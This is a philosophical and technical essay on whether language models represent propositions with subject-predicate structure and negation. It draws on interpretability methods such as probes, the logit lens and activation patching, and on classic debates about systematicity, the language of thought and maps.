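# Subject-Predicate Structure and Negation in Neural Network Representations

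## Propositions, negation and the inside of a language model

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To predict well, it has to carry information about the world. A model that continues "Paris is in" with "France" has evidently learned something about Paris, but it is much less clear what kind of thing it has learned. It may have learned a structured fact, which has a subject (Paris), attributes a property to that subject (being in France), and is incompatible with Paris not being in France. Or it may have learned only a strong, unstructured association between the two names.

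If a model holds structured facts that stand in definite relations to their negations, then someone with the right instruments could list the propositions the model represents as true and check them for contradictions. No such list exists if the model holds only associations, because an association, such as the one between Paris and France, is neither true nor false and can't be contradicted. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets such a list as a long-term goal for interpretability, the field that tries to explain AI systems in terms people can understand. In what he calls "thought logging", a second system would record an AI system's goals and judgements as they occur, such as a judgement, with confidence 0.8, that a certain chess move will win. A record of active concepts would fall well short of this because, as Chalmers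 points out, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

Correct answers from the model would not settle whether it has structured representations. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) recounts Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that systematicity (roughly, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts) is a property of representations and not of behaviour. A system without structured representations may still produce correct outputs on particular tasks, but nothing guarantees that it will continue to do so. Asking the model what it believes would not settle the question either. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) observe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model need not decode its own internal state to give a reply that accords with its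 training.

### Propositions and their parts

A proposition is what someone says in making a statement, as opposed to the words they use. The entry *Propositions* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that propositions are the sharable objects of attitudes such as belief and doubt, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Speakers of different languages can share a proposition. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" express the same proposition.

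Take three sentences:

- Paris is in France.
- Paris is not in France.
- France is in Paris.

In "Paris is in France", Paris is the subject, the thing the speaker talks about, and "is in France" is the predicate, what the speaker says about it. The predicate contains a relation, *being in*. A relation holds between things, while a property such as being old belongs to one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) explains that if Paris bears the relation *being in* to France, then Paris also has the relational property of being in France. One can therefore describe the sentence as giving Paris a property or as relating Paris to France, in that order.

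The order matters because *being in*, in the sense of being wholly inside, is an asymmetric relation, meaning that if one thing is in another, the second is not in the first. A representation that did not mark the order would leave open whether the city is in the country or the country is in the city. Philosophers who think that propositions have parts mark the order with brackets. On the pattern that the encyclopedia uses for "Jason loves Patty", the first sentence expresses [Paris [in [France]]] and the third expresses [France [in [Paris]]], with the same constituents bound together differently.

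Other philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and nobody can recover Paris or France as parts from such a set. So we shouldn't base the question about language models on a theory of what propositions are. *Subject-predicate structure* in a network is a property of its representations. The part that stands for the subject is separable from the part that stands for the predicate, and each can recombine with others. If a network with this structure can represent Paris as being in France and Rome as being in Italy, it has what it needs to represent Rome as being in France, even though that is false.

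### What a bag of words leaves out

The simplest rival to structure is a heap. Give every word a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and represent a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words:

*v*(Paris) + *v*(is) + *v*(in) + *v*(France) = *v*(France) + *v*(is) + *v*(in) + *v*(Paris)

Addition gives the same total in any order, so the first and third sentences get the same representation, which researchers call a bag of words. This problem has long been known in the study of word vectors. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey, illustrates it with "house boat" and "boat house", and *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) with a smart girl who sees a gray elephant and a smart elephant who sees a gray girl. The sum lacks *binding*, the internal linking of a property to the right subject when several subjects and properties are present. According to *Neural Hardware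 for the Language of Thought* (2025), binding is the weakest of at least four things that people mean by "predicate-argument structure", and it does not require anything like a language inside the system.

Once a representation discards word order, later processing can't recover it. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) includes a test in which the sentence pairs under one label are permutations of the pairs under the opposite label. A classifier that uses only bags of words must give both versions the same label, so no amount of training can raise its accuracy above 50 percent.

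The sum can show that a sentence contains "not", but it cannot show what the "not" applies to. "Paris is not in France" has a different sum from "Paris is in France" because it contains an extra word, but "Paris is in France and not in Spain" and "Paris is in Spain and not in France" contain exactly the same words and so have the same sum. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a second difficulty with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Colosseum" and "country" each push independently towards "Italy", and adding the pushes gives the answer. "Not" does not push towards any answer by itself, because it can attach to any concept and its contribution depends entirely on that concept.

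A model that stored only associations between words would still handle much ordinary text correctly. *From Frequency to Meaning* cites an estimate by Thomas Landauer that 80 percent of the meaning of English text comes from word choice and the other 20 percent from word order. Even if the exact figures are wrong, this makes testing difficult. Most sentences people write about Paris and France would lead to the right conclusion if read as a bag of words, so a model's success on them is little evidence that it represents structure.

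### Contradictories and contraries

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are contradictories. They cannot both be true, by the law of non-contradiction, and they cannot both be false, by the law of excluded middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces both laws to Aristotle. Contraries obey only the first law, so they cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, "This dog is black" and "This dog is white" are both false if the dog is brown.

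The difference is easy to lose when the subject is a substance that may be a gas, a liquid or a solid.

| The substance is in fact | "It is a gas" | "It is not a gas" | "It is a solid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gas | true | false | false |
| a liquid | false | true | false |
| a solid | false | true | true |

"It is not a gas" is the contradictory of "It is a gas", while "It is a solid" is only a contrary. A system that replaced "It is not a gas" with "It is a solid" would answer correctly about gases and solids but incorrectly about every liquid. It would also have to choose among contraries, since a proposition has many of them but, up to logical equivalence, only one contradictory. For example, "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is in Peru" are both contraries of "Paris is in France". "France is in Paris" is also a contrary of "Paris is in France", because they cannot both be true, but both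 would be false if Paris were in some other country.

People often state a contradictory when they mean a contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives the example of "I don't want to go", which speakers use to mean that they want not to go, although strictly it is also true of someone who does not care. The human text that a model learns from will contain "not" in both roles.

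*Polarity* is whether a statement affirms or negates its content, and it varies independently of truth. "Paris is not in Spain" is negative and true, while "Paris is in Spain" is affirmative and false. Logical negation reverses a statement's truth value and can be applied repeatedly, so negating "Paris is not in France" gives a statement equivalent to "Paris is in France". Ordinary negative statements are less informative than affirmative ones, which matters for a system that predicts text. France is the obvious way to complete "Paris is in", but nearly every country would make "Paris is not in" true, and the country most strongly associated with Paris would make it false.

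### Content and vehicle

The content of a representation is what it represents. Its vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing. Ink on a page, a spoken sentence and a pattern of numbers in a computer can all be vehicles for the content that Paris is in France. As Chalmers puts it, certain patterns of activity in a neural network might represent Paris, much as the symbol "2" represents the number two.

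Features of a representation's content do not automatically carry over to the vehicle that carries it. A map of Europe represents Paris as being in France, but no part of the map corresponds to the predicate "is in France". The same problem arises with negation. Gottlob Frege compared "Christ is immortal" with "Christ lives forever" and a few variants, and asked which of the thoughts was negative. Only the first has a negative prefix, yet the two mean much the same thing. A network could therefore represent a negative content without any component that stands for "not", and a component that responds to the word "not" could be tracking only the word. We can establish whether the vehicles inside a language model have subject-predicate structure, or mark polarity separately from everything else, only by examining them.

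### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain the design in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta that Levinstein and Herrmann examined, has 60. In each layer, *attention* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, giving some earlier tokens more weight than others. A *feed-forward block*, which is a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input.

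Zhou and colleagues write the result at the last position as a sum:

*h* = *E* + (*A*₁ + *M*₁) + (*A*₂ + *M*₂) + … + (*A*_L + *M*_L)

Here *E* is the initial vector of the last token, *A*ᵢ is what attention adds in layer *i*, *M*ᵢ is what the feed-forward block adds, and *L* is the number of layers. A final step turns *h* into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Like a bag of words, the formula is a sum of vectors, but its terms are not fixed word vectors. What attention adds at a position depends on which tokens came before and where they stood. The architecture can therefore distinguish "Paris is in France" from "France is in Paris". The formula does not determine whether a trained model does so using separable subjects and predicates.

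Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at "Paris" and "is" are therefore identical in every layer for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because "not" comes later and cannot affect them. The vector at "Paris" may contain a lot of information about the city, but it cannot contain the proposition that the sentence goes on to express, so researchers looking for a judgement about a whole statement usually read the activation at or near its last token.

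A language model can get a fact from its training or from its prompt. During training, developers adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that fix what each layer computes, so that it predicts its training text better. That text often mentions Paris, and what the model learns about Paris stays in the weights whether or not anyone asks about it. When a user writes in the prompt that Greg lives in Italy, by contrast, the weights hold nothing about this Greg. The connection between Greg and Italy exists only in the activations, and only while the model processes that text. Chalmers compares this difference to the one between standing beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, and active judgements. The two sources can also conflict, as when a user writes that Paris is in Spain.

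Training usually has two stages. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. A *post-trained model* is a base model that has been trained further as an assistant. In this second stage, people or other models rate its answers, and developers adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

### Reading information out and testing its use

A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read some property off its activations. To build one for truth, they feed the model many statements with known truth values, record an activation for each, typically at the last token, and fit the classifier to predict "true" or "false" from the recorded numbers alone. In the simplest version the classifier computes

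*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability. If the probe succeeds, *w* gives a *truth direction*, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. The probe never sees the text, so whatever it finds must have been in the activations.

A successful probe shows only that the information is *decodable*, meaning that an outsider can extract it. The model may not use it at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that high probe accuracy does not establish that later computations draw on what the probe found. A probe for truth may also detect something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. Negation is a natural check on this, because a probe that has found truth should give opposite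 results for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Levinstein and Herrmann recommend this check on principle, since formal theories of belief define belief over a set of propositions that includes the negation of each member.

The *logit lens* requires no training. It takes an activation from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final step to produce a ranking of tokens. Applied at a middle layer as the model processes "Paris is in", it might already rank "France" near the top. The method works best where the natural continuation is a single token, and *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) notes that it can be brittle in some models, for which a variant called the tuned lens adds a learned correction. Like a probe, the lens reads activations without changing them, so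 it cannot show whether the model uses the representation it reads. Several of the non-experts who tried it in a study for *PatchLens* (2026) noticed this unprompted and asked for a way to test it.

*Activation patching* is such a test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. With Paris and Rome it goes like this:

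1. Run the model on "Rome is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "Paris is in" and record the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy".
3. Run it on "Paris is in" again, but at one chosen layer and position, say the token "Paris", replace the activation with the saved one from "Rome".
4. Record the difference between the two logits again.

If the difference shifts towards "Italy", the researcher has evidence of *causal use*, meaning that the activation at that place helps to determine the answer. Repeating the procedure across layers and positions shows the *readout*, the step by which information in the activations comes to determine the model's answer. For example, a probe could detect information about polarity in a middle layer, but if that information failed to reach the output, the model would answer as if the "not" were absent.

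An *interchange intervention* is the same operation used for a stricter test, though some researchers use the two names interchangeably. The test starts with a hypothesis about the steps of the computation and checks whether the output changes exactly as the hypothesis predicts. *MURANO* (2026) names causal abstraction as the formal theory behind this kind of test. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model judging statements as true or false keeps separate records of the subject, the place and the polarity. The base sentence is "Paris is in France" and the source is "Lyon is not in Spain", both of which are true. Moving only the subject record from the source to the base should produce the output for "Lyon is in France", which is still "true". Moving only the polarity record should produce the output for "Paris is not in France", which is "false". If the supposed polarity record actually stores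 the truth of the whole statement, moving it would replace "true" with "true" and leave the output unchanged, so this swap distinguishes two hypotheses that an ordinary probe might easily confuse.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) likewise tests grammatical roles by comparing the data with two rival predictions. If representations respect sentence structure, interventions for the subject should always work on subjects and never on objects, and interventions for the object should do the reverse. If they do not, each kind of intervention should work equally well on subjects and objects.

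Interventions have weaknesses too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that the outcome can vary with the choice of prompts and the quantity measured. *Position* (2026) lists unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, including that the patched components account for all the relevant pathways and that the patch does not activate a pathway that would otherwise have stayed inactive. A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model may be using a second copy elsewhere.

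The common practice of patching activations one place at a time misses effects that depend on a combination of places, which matter especially for propositions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this practice misses in an idealised case with affine connections (a linear map plus a constant). With two places, it cannot detect 30.0 percent of the possible effects in the class the paper considers, and with five places it misses 71.4 percent. These figures come from counting the terms of a cubic polynomial that contain more than one variable, which are 3 of the 10 terms with two variables and 40 of the 56 with five. The truth of "Paris is in France" also depends on a combination, since neither Paris nor France determines it alone, and adding "not" reverses the truth value they determine together. To detect such a dependence, an experimenter has to change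 the places jointly as well as singly.

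## What makes a representation propositional

Patching can show that a model's answer depends on a particular activation, but it doesn't settle whether that activation represents a proposition. The criteria for deciding whether it does come mostly from an older dispute over whether human thoughts have parts that combine as words do. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s, and in the 1980s the dispute shifted to neural networks when they became popular as models of the mind.

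Applied to language models, one side's argument runs:

1. To understand propositions, a system must represent them in such a way that they can stand in logical relations to one another. At the least, it must treat each proposition as incompatible with its negation.
2. Representations can stand in these relations only if they have constituents that the system can reuse.
3. They can do so only if the system also has something that functions as negation.
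4. So a system without reusable constituents, or without anything that functions as negation, does not understand propositions.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise or interpret one differently. Whether to accept the premises depends largely on what counts as a constituent and how general something must be to function as negation.

### Understanding and logical relations

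A state has to represent something before it can represent a proposition. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, naturalistic theories have converged on requiring that the state carry information about what it represents and that the system use that information. Most theories also require that a representation can be wrong. Suppose that flies usually trigger a state in a frog's brain and that bees occasionally do. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents flies-or-bees and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution is to appeal to the state's function. Evolution selected the state for detecting flies, so when a bee triggers it, the frog misrepresents the bee as a fly. In a language model, training would have to give states their functions, as evolution does in the frog.

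A signal can be wrong without being propositional. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for different kinds of predator, each leading to a suitable escape, and they can raise false alarms. Camp (2021), discussing the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of representation, grants that the calls form a system but finds its systematicity thin, because each type of call is an independent unit. Nothing in the system corresponds to "there is no eagle" or "if that is an eagle, it is not a leopard". According to the first premise, such signals don't amount to understanding the proposition that there is an eagle, because grasping a claim partly means grasping what it rules out.

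Conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences, offers an argument for this premise. Millière and Buckner note the view's appeal for language models, which learn from text full of evidence about how concepts are connected. They also note the standard difficulty that if every connection contributes to meaning, a change to one part of the network could change the meaning of all the rest. Someone who learned a new fact about Paris would then mean something different by "Paris". The premise can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring only a few connections, and incompatibility with the negation is among the least controversial candidates.

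A more awkward objection is that people also make errors in reasoning. They are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism when they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models. If understanding required reliably correct inference, hardly anyone would understand anything. The premise should therefore allow mistakes, provided that the system has some general tendency to draw the right inferences and its failures are departures from that tendency. A person who asserts both that Paris is in France and that it is not has made more than a slip if they see nothing to correct when someone points this out.

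### Systematicity and the Generality Constraint

The classic argument for reusable constituents is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionism models the mind as a network of simple connected units, and they argue against the idea that such a network could replace a mind that operates on structured symbols. Their evidence is that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They contrast this with memorising a phrase book, which could teach a traveller to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position, and the obvious explanation is that the two sentences have the same parts.

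Thought shows the same pattern, so Fodor and Pylyshyn draw the same conclusion about mental representations. They extend it to animals, predicting that no one will find a creature that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but can't learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. Everyone can agree that the thought *P and Q* has *P* as part of its content, but they disagree about whether the thought's vehicle has a part that carries *P*.

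Parts in the vehicle would also explain inference. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" contains the sentence "Mary went to the store", which follows from it. A machine can therefore use one rule that detaches either half of a conjunction, whatever the conjunction is about. A network whose states have no parts might learn to go from its state for "A and B" to its state for "A". According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, it would do so because the two states had occurred together in training, and it would have to learn each case separately. With 100 basic propositions, there are 10,000 ways to fill in "A and B", and each allows two inferences, so the network would then have to learn 20,000 inferences instead of one rule.

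Gareth Evans had proposed a similar condition, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every other object *b* they can think about. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat systematicity as an observed fact that needs explaining, whereas Evans treats the constraint as part of what it is to have a thought. He explains the structure of a thought by the separate abilities a thinker exercises in having it, and does not require inner symbols.

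*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams et al., 2024) recounts how Evans proposed to detect such structure. In a toy language, 10 names and 10 predicates form 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another has learned the 100 sentence meanings one at a time. Both understand the same sentences, and sceptics such as W. V. O. Quine doubted that any evidence could distinguish the two speakers. Evans suggested teaching both a new sentence, F*z*, which contains a new name. The speaker who knows word meanings can then understand G*z* and H*z*, but the other can't. Evans also thought that one could in principle look for the difference inside the speakers. This is impractical with people, but interpretability researchers do it with neural networks.

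Philosophers disagree about how far this recombination must extend. "Julius Caesar was a prime number" combines a familiar subject with a familiar predicate, but many philosophers think it expresses no thought. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, rejects semantic restrictions of this kind. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. A weak version is enough for the second premise. A model that could combine any familiar city with any country but could not represent Caesar as prime would still have reusable parts in its representations of cities and countries.

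Experiments on whether networks generalise in this way have given mixed results. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which researchers withhold certain combinations from a transformer's artificial training data. Standard transformers score almost perfectly when they put known words into familiar structures, but fail almost completely when the structure is new, for example when phrases nest more deeply than any in training. Later work traced part of this failure to superficial features of the tests' notation, and scores improved significantly once researchers removed them. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on many small invented languages, each of whose rules it had to work out from a few examples. The network matched human accuracy on new instructions and made human-like errors, but critics replied that it failed on trivial variations. These experiments used small, specially trained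 networks, so they are better evidence of what the architecture can learn than of what any large model has learned.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have structured representations if it were used to build a symbol-processing machine, but argued that the network would then be only the machine's hardware. This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, since a network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements the symbolic system that does explain it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided connectionist from symbolic approaches. The dilemma matters for choosing between theories of the human mind, but much less for deciding whether a language model understands propositions,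 because a network that implements structured representations still has them.

### Six marks of a language-like format

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum give more recent and more detailed criteria in *The Best Game in Town*. They defend the hypothesis that much of thought takes place in a "language of thought", a system of inner representations that resembles a formal language, and describe six properties of such a format.

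| Mark | What it requires | An illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts for an individual and for each of its features | One can delete "old" from "Paris is an old city" and leave the rest intact |
| Role-filler independence | A role stays the same whatever fills it, and a filler stays the same in any role | "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
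| Predicate-argument structure | Applying a predicate to an argument yields something true or false | "is in France" applied to "Paris" |
| Logical operators | Discrete symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF | One NOT serves for Paris and for Rome |
| Inferential promiscuity | Inference can use the representations automatically, without help from natural language | A or B; not A; so B |
| Abstract conceptual content | A symbol can stand for a category without specific details | A symbol for bottles that encodes no particular shape or colour |

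Predicate-argument structure has to be in the vehicle, meaning the representation itself, and not only in its content. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that even the simplest network can express the proposition that John smokes, since a designer can assign that content to a single unit with no parts. A system can also handle negation without predicate-argument structure. The step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" works in the same way whether A is a structured sentence, an unstructured symbol or a map. Recognising that "Paris is in France" contradicts "Paris is not in France" therefore does not by itself require a separate part for Paris. Separate parts become necessary for inferences that depend on the sentence's internal structure, such as the one from "Paris is in France" to "something is in France". The second premise is therefore false for the simplest logical relation and plausible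 for the rest.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the marks as dimensions on which a format can be more or less language-like. They hypothesize that the marks tend to occur together, though many or all of them may be unnecessary. The marks are therefore more useful as a checklist of separate properties to look for in a language model than as a pass-or-fail test.

Discreteness is a matter of degree in a neural network. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, illustrates this with the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its output varies smoothly near zero, where inputs of 0 and 0.5 give 0.50 and 0.62, but is nearly binary for inputs far from zero, such as 6, which gives 0.998, and −6, which gives 0.002. A network can therefore learn to treat one distinction as nearly binary and another as graded. Boleda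 argues that language models do both, and that much of their grammatical knowledge is in near-discrete form.

The marks may also be too strict for people to meet. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, considers discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators, and argues that the predictions from each fit human cognition poorly. If Lupyan is right, anyone who requires all three for understanding propositions must deny that people understand them. A defender of the argument does better to require only abilities that people clearly have, such as recombining what they know about Paris and France and denying what they have just heard, however their brains do it.

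### One vector without separate parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a simple list of features fails to record who did what to whom as soon as there are two facts to record. A network could represent "John loves Mary" by switching on three units, labelled *John-as-subject*, *loves* and *Mary-as-object*, and "Mary loves John" would switch on a different set. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on the same six units as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because no unit records which verb goes with which people. One could add units for more specific features, such as *loves-Mary-as-subject*, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The scheme also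 gives no reason why a system that has *John-as-subject* should have *John-as-object*, since the two units have nothing in common.

In 1990 Paul Smolensky published a method that avoids these problems and still puts everything into one vector. It uses the *tensor product*, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another. One vector stands for the *filler*, such as John, and the other for the *role*, such as the lover. Let the vectors be

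John = (3, 1)  Mary = (1, 2)  lover = (1, 1)  beloved = (1, −1)

To put John in the role of lover, multiply each number for John by each number for the role, which gives (3×1, 3×1, 1×1, 1×1). Do the same for Mary as the beloved, and add the results:

John ⊗ lover = (3, 3, 1, 1)
Mary ⊗ beloved = (1, −1, 2, −2)
"John loves Mary" = (4, 2, 3, −1)

Exchanging the two people gives

"Mary loves John" = (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)

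The two sentences now have different vectors, whereas a bag of words would give (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3) for both. The first and third entries still hold those bag-of-words numbers. The second and fourth hold the difference between the lover's vector and the beloved's, so their signs reverse when the two swap roles.

Anyone who has the role vectors can get the fillers back. To find the lover in (4, 2, 3, −1), multiply each pair of numbers by the lover vector, add, and divide by 2, which is the squared length of that vector:

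(4×1 + 2×1)/2 = 3  (3×1 + (−1)×1)/2 = 1

The answer is (3, 1), which is John. The beloved vector gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is Mary. The same procedure works for any filler, and it is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. No part of (4, 2, 3, −1) is John, because each of the four numbers combines a contribution from John with one from Mary. For example, 4 is 3 + 1 and 2 is 3 − 1.

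This example represents the relation only through the roles, so hating would need two more roles and longer role vectors. Adding the vectors for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" gives the same result as adding those for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary", because in both sums the lover is John plus Bill and the beloved is Mary plus Sally. Treating each sentence as a filler and binding it to its own role, such as *first conjunct*, distinguishes the two cases. With two-number roles, each level of embedding doubles the length of the vector, from four numbers to eight and so on.

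*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's method among several proposed answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but says it was generally unclear whether the models met the challenge. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that tensor products do not meet it. In their view, such models can simulate the combining of parts but do not preserve the identity of the original elements, and so give up role-filler independence. They are right that the symbol for John does not occur in the combined vector as "John" occurs in "John loves Mary". A process that could respond only to symbols written out separately could not use the combined vector.

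But a network isn't limited to such processes. Networks routinely multiply by fixed vectors and add, so a later layer could recover John from (4, 2, 3, −1) in one step and use the result. If it does, then John is separable from the role and can be combined with other roles, which is all that subject-predicate structure requires. The second premise is therefore defensible only if "constituent" means something the system can recover and reuse, rather than something that occupies its own place. An experimenter can't settle the matter by searching for a neuron that stands for John. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether real language models bind properties to subjects in a similar way, which is an empirical question.

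### Maps, monkeys and other cases without a "not"

Maps are a hard case because they are clearly structured and useful for reasoning, yet do not work like sentences. Camp identifies four features that the main accounts of propositional structure attribute to the operation that combines elements. The operation takes a small number of discrete elements. It is general, and can combine elements of very many kinds. It is asymmetrical, as when a predicate applies to a subject but not the reverse. It is also recursive, so its output can serve as its input. Negation in logic is recursive in this sense, since one can negate a negation.

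Many maps meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's original standard. The symbols on a map make a fixed contribution to what the whole represents, and anyone who can read a map with the church north of the pond can read one with the pond north of the church. But Camp points out that placing a marker on a map can only mean that something is at a certain place. A map can represent Paris as north of Lyon but not as older than Lyon. A family tree is similarly limited, because joining two branches always means common ancestry. Predication, by contrast, does little more than apply a property to an object, so a sentence can attribute nearly any property to nearly any object.

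Leaving something off a map also means more than leaving it out of a sentence. In Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi's semantics for maps, which Camp discusses, a map that marks forest in green is true only if the green regions are forested and all the other regions are not. The sentence "this region is forested" implies nothing about other regions. A map therefore carries a lot of negative information without a symbol for "not", but it can't deny one thing and leave the rest open. To show on a map of Europe that Paris is not in Spain, a mapmaker has to either put Paris somewhere else or leave it off, which represents Europe as having no Paris.

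Suppose a map covers three regions, each either forested or not, so that there are 2³ = 8 possible maps. Any two of them are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be correct but are both false if a third is correct. The contradictory of a given map is the claim that one of the other seven is correct, and none of the eight maps expresses that claim. A mapmaker could invent a mark for it, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that one might attach logical operators to maps, but the operator would be an addition to how maps themselves represent.

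Some networks seem to contain representations of this kind. Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When experimenters altered the internal record of one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the model uses this record, although later studies suggest that it maintains the record with many local and sometimes conflicting rules. A square is black, white or empty, and these are contraries. A network could track all three states correctly without being able to represent merely that a square is not black.

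The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has proposed that creatures without language may have a forerunner of negation, consisting of pairs of contrary concepts such as presence and absence. A predator at a waterhole could represent a gazelle as absent, and treat absence as incompatible with presence, without representing that it is *not* the case that a gazelle is there. This would support some simple reasoning by elimination, but the animal would have to acquire each pair separately and would have no single operation that applies to any content. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require a negation operator to be the same whatever proposition it negates. Reasoning with contraries also goes wrong wherever they leave a middle ground, as black and white do.

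Researchers disagree about how much negation animals have. In one common experiment, a researcher hides food in one of two cups and then reveals that one cup is empty. An animal that goes to the other cup may have reasoned "A or B; not A; so B", or it may have merely stopped expecting food in the empty cup and gone to the only other place where food might be. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts that some non-linguistic systems have some of the six marks but finds no good evidence that they include symbols for logical connectives. The same two kinds of explanation are possible whenever a language model solves a problem by elimination.

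A system could also use rejection instead of negation. It might mark "Paris is in Spain" as false, or decline to act on it, without representing the proposition that Paris is not in Spain. Rejection applies only to a whole claim, whereas negation can occur inside a larger one, as in "if Paris is not in Spain, the train does not stop there". A speaker can say this without rejecting anything. If a network gives "Paris is in Spain" a low truth score, that shows at most that it rejects the claim.

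The third premise should require more than incompatibility, which rival maps also have, but it should not require a separate NOT symbol at the outset. A reasonable middle position is that something functions as negation if it turns any proposition the system can represent into its contradictory, can apply to its own results, and can occur inside larger thoughts. Maps do not meet this standard, and neither do the animals that Bermúdez describes.

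### Propositional attitudes without inner sentences

Some philosophers accept that understanding involves logical relations but deny that these relations require any particular internal structure. Robert Stalnaker is the leading example. He takes propositions to be sets of possible worlds and explains belief by what an agent is disposed to do, without reference to inner sentences. Negation then needs no separate account, because the negation of a proposition is the set of all the other worlds.

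A system could do this by keeping a set of the eight forest maps that it has not yet ruled out. "The first region is forested" corresponds to four of the maps, and its negation to the other four. "The first two regions are not both forested" corresponds to six, which no single map could express. There are 2⁸ = 256 such sets, one for every proposition about which regions are forested. The negation of each proposition corresponds to the maps left out of its set, so the system can represent every negation without containing a symbol for "not", a subject or a predicate.

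The list of maps would also be too long for any physical system to store. With 300 regions there would be 2³⁰⁰ maps, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system would therefore need a compact way to encode the set. Fodor's side can reply that the compact ways we know of involve reusable parts. This changes the second premise from a claim about what understanding is into a claim about what a finite system needs to achieve it, which Stalnaker could accept.

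Stalnaker's view has its own problems. "Paris is in France" and its double negation are true in the same possible worlds, so they count as one proposition, which seems harmless. But every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so all mathematical truths also count as one proposition, and anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 believes every theorem. A contradiction is true in no possible world, so it is hard to say what someone with contradictory beliefs believes. Stalnaker responds by dividing such a person's beliefs into several internally consistent belief states that guide behaviour on different occasions. Camp observes that, on the possible-worlds approach in general, the differences that other theorists find in the structure of propositions reappear as differences in the form in which a system presents the same information.

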